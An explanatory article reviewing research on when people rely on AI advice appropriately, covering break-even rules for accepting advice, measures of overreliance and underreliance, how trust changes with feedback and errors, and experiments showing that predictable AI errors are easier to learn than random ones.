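# How consistent behaviour and explanations affect when people rely on AI advice

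## What does it mean to rely on AI advice well?

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, either accepting the advice or overriding it with their own answer. Some doctors work this way when screening for breast cancer, as do some lenders when deciding on loans. The outcome may show whether the advice was right, but it often comes late or never. For instance, a lender who turns down an applicant does not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

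Relying on AI advice well means telling when it is right and when it is wrong, because a person who accepts all of it accepts its mistakes, and a person who rejects all of it gets no use from it. Suppose a driver commutes with a navigation app. The app picks the faster of two routes on most days, but its traffic data leave out football matches, so on match days it sends drivers past the stadium and into a jam. *Reliance* means following the advice in a decision, here by taking the recommended route. If the driver follows the app into the match-day jam, that is *overreliance*, which means following wrong advice. If the driver ignores the app on a day without a match, when it has the better route, that is *underreliance*, which means rejecting right advice.

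The driver's beliefs about when the app succeeds and fails form a *mental model*, perhaps "fine except on match days". The *error boundary* is the actual division between the cases the app gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The two can differ because the app may also fail in snow, and a driver who has never used it in snow has no way of knowing that. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reduced the user's problem to the question "When does the AI err?" *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines the mental model as a function that assigns true or false to every input according to whether the user trusts the AI to get it right. The error boundary is the same kind of function, but its values depend on whether the AI actually gets the input right, so a researcher can compare the two case by case.

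Judging the app's advice case by case helps only if its errors have a pattern the driver can learn. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If the app failed at random, the driver would do best to follow it every day if it was better on average than their own judgement, and otherwise to leave it off.

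### Trust and reliance

The idea that people should rely on a machine selectively is older than current AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, starts from cases where people failed to do this. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See called these failures *misuse* and *disuse*, existing terms that correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

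They also distinguished trust from reliance, and later work depends on this distinction. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and the person stands to lose, while reliance is a behaviour. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a bank customer does not trust the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

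Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people predict, with help from an AI prediction, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants' reported trust correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation between people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a closer link between people's reported reliance and how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425), but this still accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation.

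The word "calibrated" can describe either the user or the AI. For Lee and See, a person's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. *Calibrated reliance*, which many authors call appropriate reliance, applies this idea to behaviour: the person follows advice when it is likely enough to be right and overrides it otherwise. A *confidence score* is the AI's stated probability that its advice is right. *Calibrated confidence* means that these scores match the actual success rate, so that about 80 per cent of the cases marked 80 per cent turn out right. This is a property of the system, whether or not anyone looks at the scores. A user can therefore rely badly on an AI with calibrated confidence by ignoring its scores, or rely well on an AI that reports 99 per cent for everything, having learned from experience where it fails.

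Trust that is right on average can still be wrong on a given day. Suppose the navigation app is right on nine days in ten and the driver trusts it exactly that much every day. The driver's trust is calibrated overall, but the driver still follows the app into the match-day jam. This trust lacks what Lee and See call *specificity*, the degree to which trust follows the capability of a particular function or the circumstances of the moment.

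### When accepting pays

How likely is "likely enough"? The answer depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the advice is right. Accepting right advice brings a gain and accepting wrong advice brings a loss, so accepting is worth, on average,

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

A person who wants the best average result should accept when this exceeds the value of deciding alone. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

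p > (value of deciding alone + loss) / (gain + loss).

In a sorting experiment by Bansal and colleagues, accepting right advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and deciding alone is worth 0. Accepting breaks even when the probability p that the advice is right is 16 / 20 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, accepting earns 2 cents on average (3.6 − 1.6). At p = 0.7, it loses 2 cents (2.8 − 4.8), so at these stakes it is better to refuse the advice even though it is usually right.

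Deciding alone is seldom worth exactly nothing, since people have skills of their own and their time has a price. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked both into the rule. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. A person who solves the case unaided is right with probability a and spends λ in effort. Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p)β, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Setting the first at least equal to the second and simplifying gives

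p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

If solving the case takes no effort, the person should accept the advice whenever the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. Effort lowers this threshold, and a heavier penalty for mistakes moves it back up towards a, the person's own chance of being right. For a person who is never wrong, the threshold is 0.75 if the effort of solving the case is equivalent to half the reward and the penalty equals the reward. The same formula applies to the cent payoffs. In units of 4 cents, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 4, so a person who is never wrong but whose effort is equivalent to the whole reward has a threshold of 1 − 1/5, again 0.8.

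The derivation assumes that the user calculates expected values, is equally accurate on every case and can treat the AI's confidence as a true probability. Real users depart from all three assumptions. The last is the hardest to meet, because the arithmetic is easy once p is known, but users usually don't know p.

Under this rule, even a user who relies on advice well will sometimes overrely. If the advice in each of 100 cases has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and nothing distinguishes the good advice from the bad, a user who accepts all of it can expect to follow wrong advice ten times and still earn 200 cents (90 × 4 − 10 × 16). A user who refuses all of it never overrelies but earns nothing. A study that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure of judgement therefore counts some sound decisions as failures.

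### How studies measure reliance

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers and can score what people do. The simplest score is *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer without the advice. Most studies therefore ask for an initial answer, show the advice, and then let the person revise. This procedure comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. It lets researchers compute a *switch rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The two scores can differ widely. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI in 73 per cent of cases, but those who had answered first switched in only 35 per cent of their disagreements.

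Switching may be wise or foolish, so Schemmer and colleagues split it by who was right:

- *Relative AI reliance* looks at cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* looks at cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

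Both measures range from 0 to 1. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

The two figures need to be read together, because someone who switches in 30 per cent of disagreements, whatever the advice, scores 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.70 on relative self-reliance. Switching indiscriminately always gives scores that add up to 1, so a sum above 1 indicates that a person can tell good advice from bad. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. In the group that saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.9 per cent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants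 could recognise wrong advice. But participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice, so a general reluctance to switch explains the result better than an ability to recognise wrong advice does.

Average accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a person faces 100 yes-or-no cases and would get 60 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. In the 80 cases the AI gets right, the person's first answer is right 48 times and wrong 32 times. In the other 20, it is right 12 times and wrong 8 times. When the AI agrees with the first answer, the person keeps it. The designers test two versions of the interface to see how often the person switches when the AI disagrees. The person switches in a quarter of these cases with the plain version and in three quarters with a more persuasive one.

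| | Plain version | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 32) | 8 | 24 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 12) | 3 | 9 |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 65 | 75 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 11 | 17 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises by ten points, but overreliance also rises, from 11 cases to 17. The person is no better at telling good advice from bad, since the two relative scores add up to 1 in both columns. The gain comes entirely from deferring more often to an AI that is right in most disagreements, and it would shrink or reverse if the AI got worse. The six additional cases of overreliance also raise a question of responsibility, because the person had the right answer and gave it up on the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as ethically different from a mistake the person would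 have made anyway.

Real data show a similar pattern. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and gave one group advice from three AIs, each right in 70 per cent of cases. When the three were unanimous, participants who had first disagreed with them ended up right 57 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent when the panel was split. Relative AI reliance was higher with a unanimous panel (0.90 against 0.46), but relative self-reliance was lower (0.21 against 0.60), so participants who were initially right switched to a unanimous panel's wrong answer about four times in five. The panel was unanimous on different cases from those on which it split, so differences between the cases, rather than consensus, may explain some of the gap.

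Asking participants for an initial answer may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who answered before seeing the advice overrelied on it more than those who saw it at once, although earlier work had suggested the opposite. The experiment used a simulated AI and imaginary stakes, so the result may not carry over to working life, but it means that scores from the two procedures are not interchangeable.

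### Present practice

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 experiments that measured it from behaviour. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, thirteen overreliance and only eight underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Twenty asked participants for an initial answer.

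These counts rest on competing definitions of overreliance. Ten of the studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in looking at whether people changed their minds. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. The choice of definition can change the overreliance rate a good deal, even for the same person's behaviour. In the plain version of the example above, the person followed wrong advice in 11 of 20 cases, or 55 per cent. Excluding the eight cases in which the person had already made the same mistake unprompted leaves 3 of 12, or 25 per cent. The formula in the review's own appendix divides those three cases by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 7 per cent. It is therefore unsafe to compare rates across studies without checking the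 denominator.

Researchers still use the traditional split between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time.

The evidence is more limited than the number of experiments suggests. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people, often for tasks outside their expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Nearly all assumed a known right answer, which generated text often lacks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice, where it is hard to say what counts as following wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis also found that most experiments treat reliance as fixed, and few track how it changes as people gain experience with a system. This is a serious gap because experience is the main guide most users have.

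### Aids to better reliance

Whichever measure is used, a user needs some estimate of p for the case at hand to apply the break-even rule. Designers have tried several ways to provide this estimate, and at least one approach that doesn't require it.

*Regular behaviour* lets users learn the AI's error boundary for themselves, because the AI fails on the same recognisable kind of case each time. An *explanation* adds reasons, highlighted features or a written rationale to the advice, in the hope that bad advice will come with visibly bad reasons. *Statements of confidence or known failures* tell users more directly how reliable the AI is, either with a score for the single case or with details of how it performs on particular groups of cases, which *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls behaviour descriptions. A *binding option set* requires users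 to pick from a list, so they no longer choose between accepting and overriding the advice. One example is a *prediction set*, a short list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

Some systems also withhold advice. After the AI produces its output, a *post-hoc filter* determines whether the user sees it. The result may be *abstention*, where the system gives no advice on a case and, if it is transparent, tells the user so. Filtering changes which advice people see, and therefore the experience from which they learn when to accept it.

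## How do people learn from experience when an AI is right?

Learning from feedback is a cycle of four steps. A person starts with a belief about how often the AI is right, uses it to predict whether the next piece of advice will be right, sees the outcome, and corrects the belief. One simple rule for the correction is

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief).

The outcome counts as 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the error moves the person's belief. Suppose the driver with the navigation app believes the app is right 80 per cent of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. A correct recommendation raises the belief to 82 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 72 per cent. The wrong one moves the belief four times as far because the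 driver expected it less.

Over many days, the belief settles near the app's average success rate. To rely on the app selectively, the driver also has to connect its successes and failures to something they can see in advance, such as a scheduled match or the app's own confidence score.

### Learning to read a confidence score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how an AI's confidence scores relate to its accuracy. They gave 200 people recruited online 50 trials each. On each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10 per cent. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half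 the time, so a participant who always gave the same answer would be right on about half the trials.

Each participant saw an AI whose confidence was related to its accuracy in one of four ways. The table shows the AI's typical confidence score for right and wrong answers, and how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right at the start and at the end.

| Mapping | Typical score, AI right | Typical score, AI wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
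|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first three conditions, a higher score always made a right answer more likely, so participants only had to find the right cut-off. A score of 50 per cent almost always meant a wrong answer from the overconfident AI and a right one from the underconfident AI. People learned to do this well. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers at first and 19 per cent by the end.

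The reversed mapping was much harder. Participants began below chance, as people would if they assumed that a confident answer is a good one. The final average of 69 per cent includes both participants who learned the mapping and the 44 per cent who never did. Li and Steyvers defined failure to learn as scoring no more than 60 per cent over the last 20 trials. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15 per cent failed to learn.

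### How the correction works

To explain these results, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy. The model uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which are 0 at a probability of 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about −2.2 at 10 per cent. The translation is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

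The intercept b is baseline trust, and raising it lifts the person's belief at every score. The slope w is sensitivity to confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the scores at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores them, and someone with a negative w reads them backwards. After each outcome, the prediction error changes both:

change in b = learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy)

change in w = learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy) × log-odds of stated confidence.

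Because of the last factor, people learn most about the confidence scores when the scores are extreme. The factor is zero at a stated confidence of 50 per cent, so the outcome then changes only baseline trust.

According to the model, participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. Suppose a person with these values sees advice marked 90 per cent, and the advice turns out wrong. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both parameters, the update runs as follows:

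- Before the outcome, the log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, a belief of 89.2 per cent.
- The prediction error is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
- Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
- Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
- The next time the AI states 90 per cent, the log-odds are 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179, a belief of 76.5 per cent.

One confident mistake therefore lowers the person's belief in advice with that score by almost 13 points, whereas a right answer would have raised it by only about one point. With the same learning rate, it takes six right answers in a row, all marked 90 per cent, to bring the belief back above its starting point. The mistake also flattens the line, so belief in advice marked 10 per cent rises from 29 to 43 per cent, although the person has seen no such advice succeed.

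In the fitted model, learning rates differ between people and between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, for example, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. By trial 50, baseline trust had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident AI. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three conditions where higher scores meant the AI was more likely to be right.

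The people who failed to learn the reversed mapping ended with an average slope of 0.01, against −2.15 for those who succeeded. Both groups started with positive slopes, so those who failed had stopped treating high scores as a good sign but had not begun treating them as a bad one. Li and Steyvers attribute this to much lower learning rates for sensitivity. That is plausible, but they sorted people by late accuracy, which would tend to put fast learners in one group whatever the cause. The model matches 75 per cent of individual judgements, so it describes the general course of learning better than it predicts individual decisions.

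Unlike most users, participants in the dot task had no knowledge of their own that they could use to check an answer or form a view to weigh against it. The break-even rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the user's, and this experiment tests only whether people can learn the AI's. The signal was also unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time. Feedback was immediate throughout the session, which lasted about nine minutes.

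### First impressions

Users who know the subject can spot some errors before they see the outcome, but this makes them sensitive to the order in which errors appear. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each had a species label from a simulated classifier and highlights marking the regions the label was supposedly based on. The classifier got 19 right and 21 wrong. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year, while others knew little or nothing about it.

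Trained participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors came. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and hardly raised it, even though almost all the labels in the second half of their session were correct. In their written comments, only 8 of these 27 people described an increase in trust, and 11 said that they distrusted the system regardless. The novices trusted the system highly in either order and overestimated its accuracy. They did not learn from the errors because they had no answers to check the labels against and knew too little to notice the mistakes.

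These are trust ratings rather than measures of reliance, and few real systems make all their mistakes in one block. Still, the result suggests that early mistakes can keep trust low even after the AI's advice improves.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a practice session, one possible way to control first impressions, with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Most participants worked through eight practice cases, correcting the AI's highlighted words and then learning whether its advice had been right. A control group did the same cases without feedback. The practice did not help. Across the groups that received feedback, relative AI reliance fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and relative self-reliance from 0.64 to 0.61, so people rejected more good advice without getting better at resisting bad advice. Relative AI reliance fell most when the AI's mistakes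 came first (0.43 to 0.29), but the differences between orders were not statistically significant.

The choice of practice cases may partly explain the problem. Half of the advice in them was wrong, whereas the AI was right eight times in ten in the main task. Yet participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed close to six in ten before and after. Eight practice cases may be too few for people to learn which advice to reject, especially when the errors have no obvious pattern.

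### Losing trust and regaining it

Trust often falls sharply after a visible error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could choose whether their bonus depended on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, participants predicted how well business students had done. Some had already seen 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results. They chose the model less often than participants who had not seen it perform, and their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2. Dietvorst and colleagues called this preference for a human over a better algorithm *algorithm aversion*.

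Participants who had seen the model and the human side by side were also reluctant to choose the model. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of them had seen it do better than the human. Even these participants were reluctant to choose it, though in one study the difference was not statistically clear.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, it missed a student's true ranking by 23 percentiles on average, and people who had never seen it work may have expected better. But they misjudged how it compared with the human forecasts, which missed by 27. Seeing the human's errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human, and most people who felt equally confident in both chose the human. Participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus round, so the studies show when people give up on an algorithm, not how they pick out its bad advice.

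Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long people's trust stays lower after an AI is confidently wrong. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. For one group, the scores were informative throughout. A second group saw five confidently wrong answers after the tenth question, followed by 45 questions with informative scores. The second group bet 5 cents on average, against 7 cents in the first, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent. The effect was smaller when the five answers were right but had low confidence scores.

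In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident errors and found that a single one had no clear effect. After five, participants judged the AI correctly in 86 per cent of cases up to question 40 and in 90 per cent after that, close to the undisturbed group's 92 per cent. Their bets stayed at about 5.4 cents, while the undisturbed group bet 6.6 and later 6.8. They had largely relearned how to read the scores but still bet less on their judgements. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but it also measures self-confidence, because a participant could have bet the full 10 cents that an answer was wrong.

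*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that, in one experiment, people's trust rose over time as they saw an accurate system succeed. When following the AI had led to a worse result, their trust dropped and their next prediction tended to be worse too. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

Sharp losses might suggest that people overreact to evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found the opposite when they compared 240 people with a Bayesian learner, one who weighs each outcome exactly as probability theory requires. For such a learner, the correction after outcome number t is

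(outcome − old belief) / (n + t),

where n expresses how firmly the person held the initial belief, counted in imaginary earlier outcomes. This has the same form as the rule at the start of the section, but the learning rate shrinks as evidence builds up. If the driver's belief of 80 per cent carries the weight of nine earlier days, the first failure should lower it to 72 per cent. Participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribed, which would leave the driver at 76.

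The findings are compatible. A failure is more surprising than a success to anyone who expects success, so even a cautious learner loses more trust after one failure than they regain after one success. Slow updating then delays the recovery. A modest change in belief can also cause a large change in behaviour if it takes people past the point where they would rather decide alone. In daily use, recovery is harder still because people who stop consulting a system no longer see when it is right.

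### Missing and delayed feedback

All this learning depends on finding out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't find out. In their third experiment, students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model or received a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time, and only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the model always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was very confident about.

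Among those who held conversations and received feedback, 67 per cent gave in on the fifth question if the model had been right on the first four, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, four wrong answers did not reduce the model's influence. In that group, 38 per cent gave in after four right answers and 48 per cent after four wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

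The 67 per cent figure also shows that learning correctly from experience can lead to mistakes. These participants had correctly learned that the model had a perfect record, and this led most of them to abandon a right answer. A good record is evidence of how the model usually performs, and they had no sign that this case was different.

During the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they went along with it less often if it was wrong (48 per cent) than if it was right (81 per cent). But rejecting an answer did not make them more careful later. They seem to have needed confirmation that they had been right to object before an error made them trust the model less.

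Trust in these experiments tended to start high and fall with evidence of error. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people accepted the language model's position in 83 per cent of first-question disagreements, against 50 per cent for a human adviser. A poor record also reduced the model's influence more than a human adviser's. On the final question, the model persuaded 90 per cent of participants after a perfect record and 55 per cent after getting half the answers right, while human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent respectively. This fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people penalise a machine's errors more heavily than a person's. The models were instructed to persuade, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

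*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment with AI recommendations on whether someone was over or under 21, also gave no feedback and also found no learning over time in the aggregate. Experience without seeing outcomes can even increase confidence for poor reasons. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and removed a key step from the AI's suggested plans. Their second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, but those who took or relied on it failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information.

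Delayed feedback is probably more common than no feedback, but Jones and colleagues discuss it without testing it, and Li and Steyvers list it as an open question. It may take months to find out whether advice on money, diet or careers was good, and by then other causes have affected the result.

Researchers have seldom studied feedback in any form. A survey cited in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decision making told participants the outcomes. In the paper's own analysis of past experiments, feedback was associated with better joint human-AI performance, but only where the AI also explained its advice. This estimate is uncertain because its interval reaches down to zero and it compares separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

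### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Many people now use one AI system for unrelated tasks, so what they learn in one affects how they approach the next. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, in varying order. They completed ten trials of each task, with feedback after every trial. The simulated AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on trip planning and 90 per cent on the picture questions. For every 10 points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. This result allows for some people being generally more optimistic than others; a simpler analysis gave 4.3 points.

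Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that standard may be too strict. The same system was used in all three tasks, so a person with no other information could sensibly treat its performance in one as weak evidence about another. The danger is carrying over more than the evidence supports. Here, a good experience with pictures would have raised expectations of an AI that failed at grammar seven times in ten.

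Distrust also spreads to other types of question. When Dhuliawala and colleagues confined the confident errors to either trivia or mathematics questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People noticed which type had the errors, but more than half of the drop still carried over to the other type.

What people infer from an AI's past performance also depends on which tasks they consider difficult. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises two earlier experiments. Vafa and colleagues found that people could use another person's performance on one task to predict how that person would do on a different task, but made poor predictions for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume the tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the model. This assumption can lead someone to draw the wrong lesson from accurate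 feedback. For example, they may see an AI solve a problem most people find hard and conclude that it will also solve the easy ones.

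## Which kinds of AI error are easiest to learn?

Two equally accurate AIs can differ in how easy they are to work with, because one may fail in a way users can recognise while the other's errors look haphazard. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues describe three properties that affect how hard it is to learn when an AI fails.

*Parsimony* is high when a short rule describes the errors. Suppose an AI that advises doctors fails on patients who are older and have high blood pressure. The rule for these errors has two conditions, or *literals*, joined by "and" to make a *conjunction*. If the AI also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure, the rule needs two conjunctions joined by "or", so it is less parsimonious.

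*Stochasticity* is how loosely the rule holds. Errors are non-stochastic if the AI fails on every case that fits the rule and on no others. If the navigation app got one match day in ten right, its match-day rule would be slightly stochastic. A rule may hold loosely because the outcome is partly random, or because the developers chose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. It may also seem to hold loosely because the user and the AI have different information. If the app is right when the match is small, but the driver can't tell which matches are small, its failures on match days will look random to them.

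*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. With three yes-or-no features, there are 12 possible rules of the form "old and high blood pressure", and with six there are 60. If a rule can combine two of these, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 1,770 with six.

### The Marvin experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties in the sorting game whose payoffs appeared earlier. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and a simulated AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player either accepts the recommendation, gaining 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 if it is wrong, or presses a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The player sees the result at once. The game sets at random which objects count as defective, so players can't learn to sort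 the objects themselves and can only earn money by learning when to accept Marvin's advice.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To remove spam, they dropped the worst-performing quarter. This probably also removed some people who tried but never found the rule, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

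On average, workers' earnings moved closer over time to those of someone who knew exactly when Marvin failed. This learning can be uneven, as one worker's choices show. Marvin failed on all small circles, whatever their colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and lost money on several of them. The worker then learned to override Marvin on the blue ones, but accepted wrong advice on a red one again. The worker began rejecting Marvin's advice on every small circle only after that mistake. Most of the errors came before round 45.

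Bansal and colleagues call the worker's first rule *over-fitted*, meaning it was too narrow and missed some of Marvin's errors. An *over-generalised* rule, such as rejecting the advice on all small objects, is too broad. At these payoffs, a rule that is too narrow is the more expensive mistake, since each missed error costs 16 cents and each needless override gives up only 4.

Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one conjunction, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". The researchers varied which colours, shapes and sizes appeared in the rule, so the result did not depend on one feature being especially noticeable. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

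For a given number of features, team scores rose when the single conjunction contained more literals, which seems to contradict the case for short rules. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific. If each feature has two equally common values, "red" describes half of all objects, "red and square" a quarter, and "small, red and square" an eighth. But if errors also become rarer, even a worker who learns nothing will lose less money. The same problem affects the comparison between one conjunction and two, because adding a second conjunction usually increases the number of objects the rule covers. Team scores therefore measure how well people learned the rule only if the total number of errors stays the same.

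### When the rule holds only some of the time

To test the effect of stochasticity, the researchers varied how often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that did not. The table gives these rates, the average payoff from accepting the advice, and how workers' choices changed.

| Error rate outside the rule | Error rate inside the rule | Value of accepting outside | Value of accepting inside | Workers' choices |
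|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents | Improved towards 100% correct |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% correct |

In the first three conditions, Marvin was always right outside the rule, and workers improved with practice, but learning was harder when the rule predicted errors less reliably. With a 70 per cent error rate inside the rule, there were more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the workers accepted its advice. Some of this caution may have been sensible. Accepting advice on an object that fits the rule loses 10 cents on average, so refusing it is a good decision even if Marvin turns out to be right.

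The last condition was much harder. When errors occur only on objects that fit the rule, every error shows the worker the kind of object to avoid. In this condition, errors could also occur on other objects, and those errors were misleading. Suppose a quarter of the objects fit the rule. In 100 rounds, Marvin would make about 21 errors on those objects and 11 on the others, so about a third of its errors would be misleading.

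Workers also had less to gain from finding the rule in this condition. Marvin was right 85 per cent of the time on objects the rule didn't cover, only just above the 80 per cent needed to break even. Under the same assumption about the objects, someone who knew the rule perfectly would earn only 0.75 cents a round more than someone who always pressed "compute", compared with 3 cents more in the other conditions. The poor results may therefore partly reflect weak incentives. An experiment that varied the noise while keeping the reward for learning constant would separate the effect of noise from that of incentives.

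### How much accuracy is predictability worth?

Under the game's payoffs, a predictable AI can earn the user more than a more accurate one. Suppose one AI is right in 80 per cent of cases and its errors follow a rule the user knows. The user accepts its advice when it is right and presses "compute" in the other cases, earning an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per case. A second AI is right 90 per cent of the time but fails at random. Accepting all its advice earns an average of 2.0 cents per case, as in the earlier example, so the user earns 60 per cent more with the less accurate AI.

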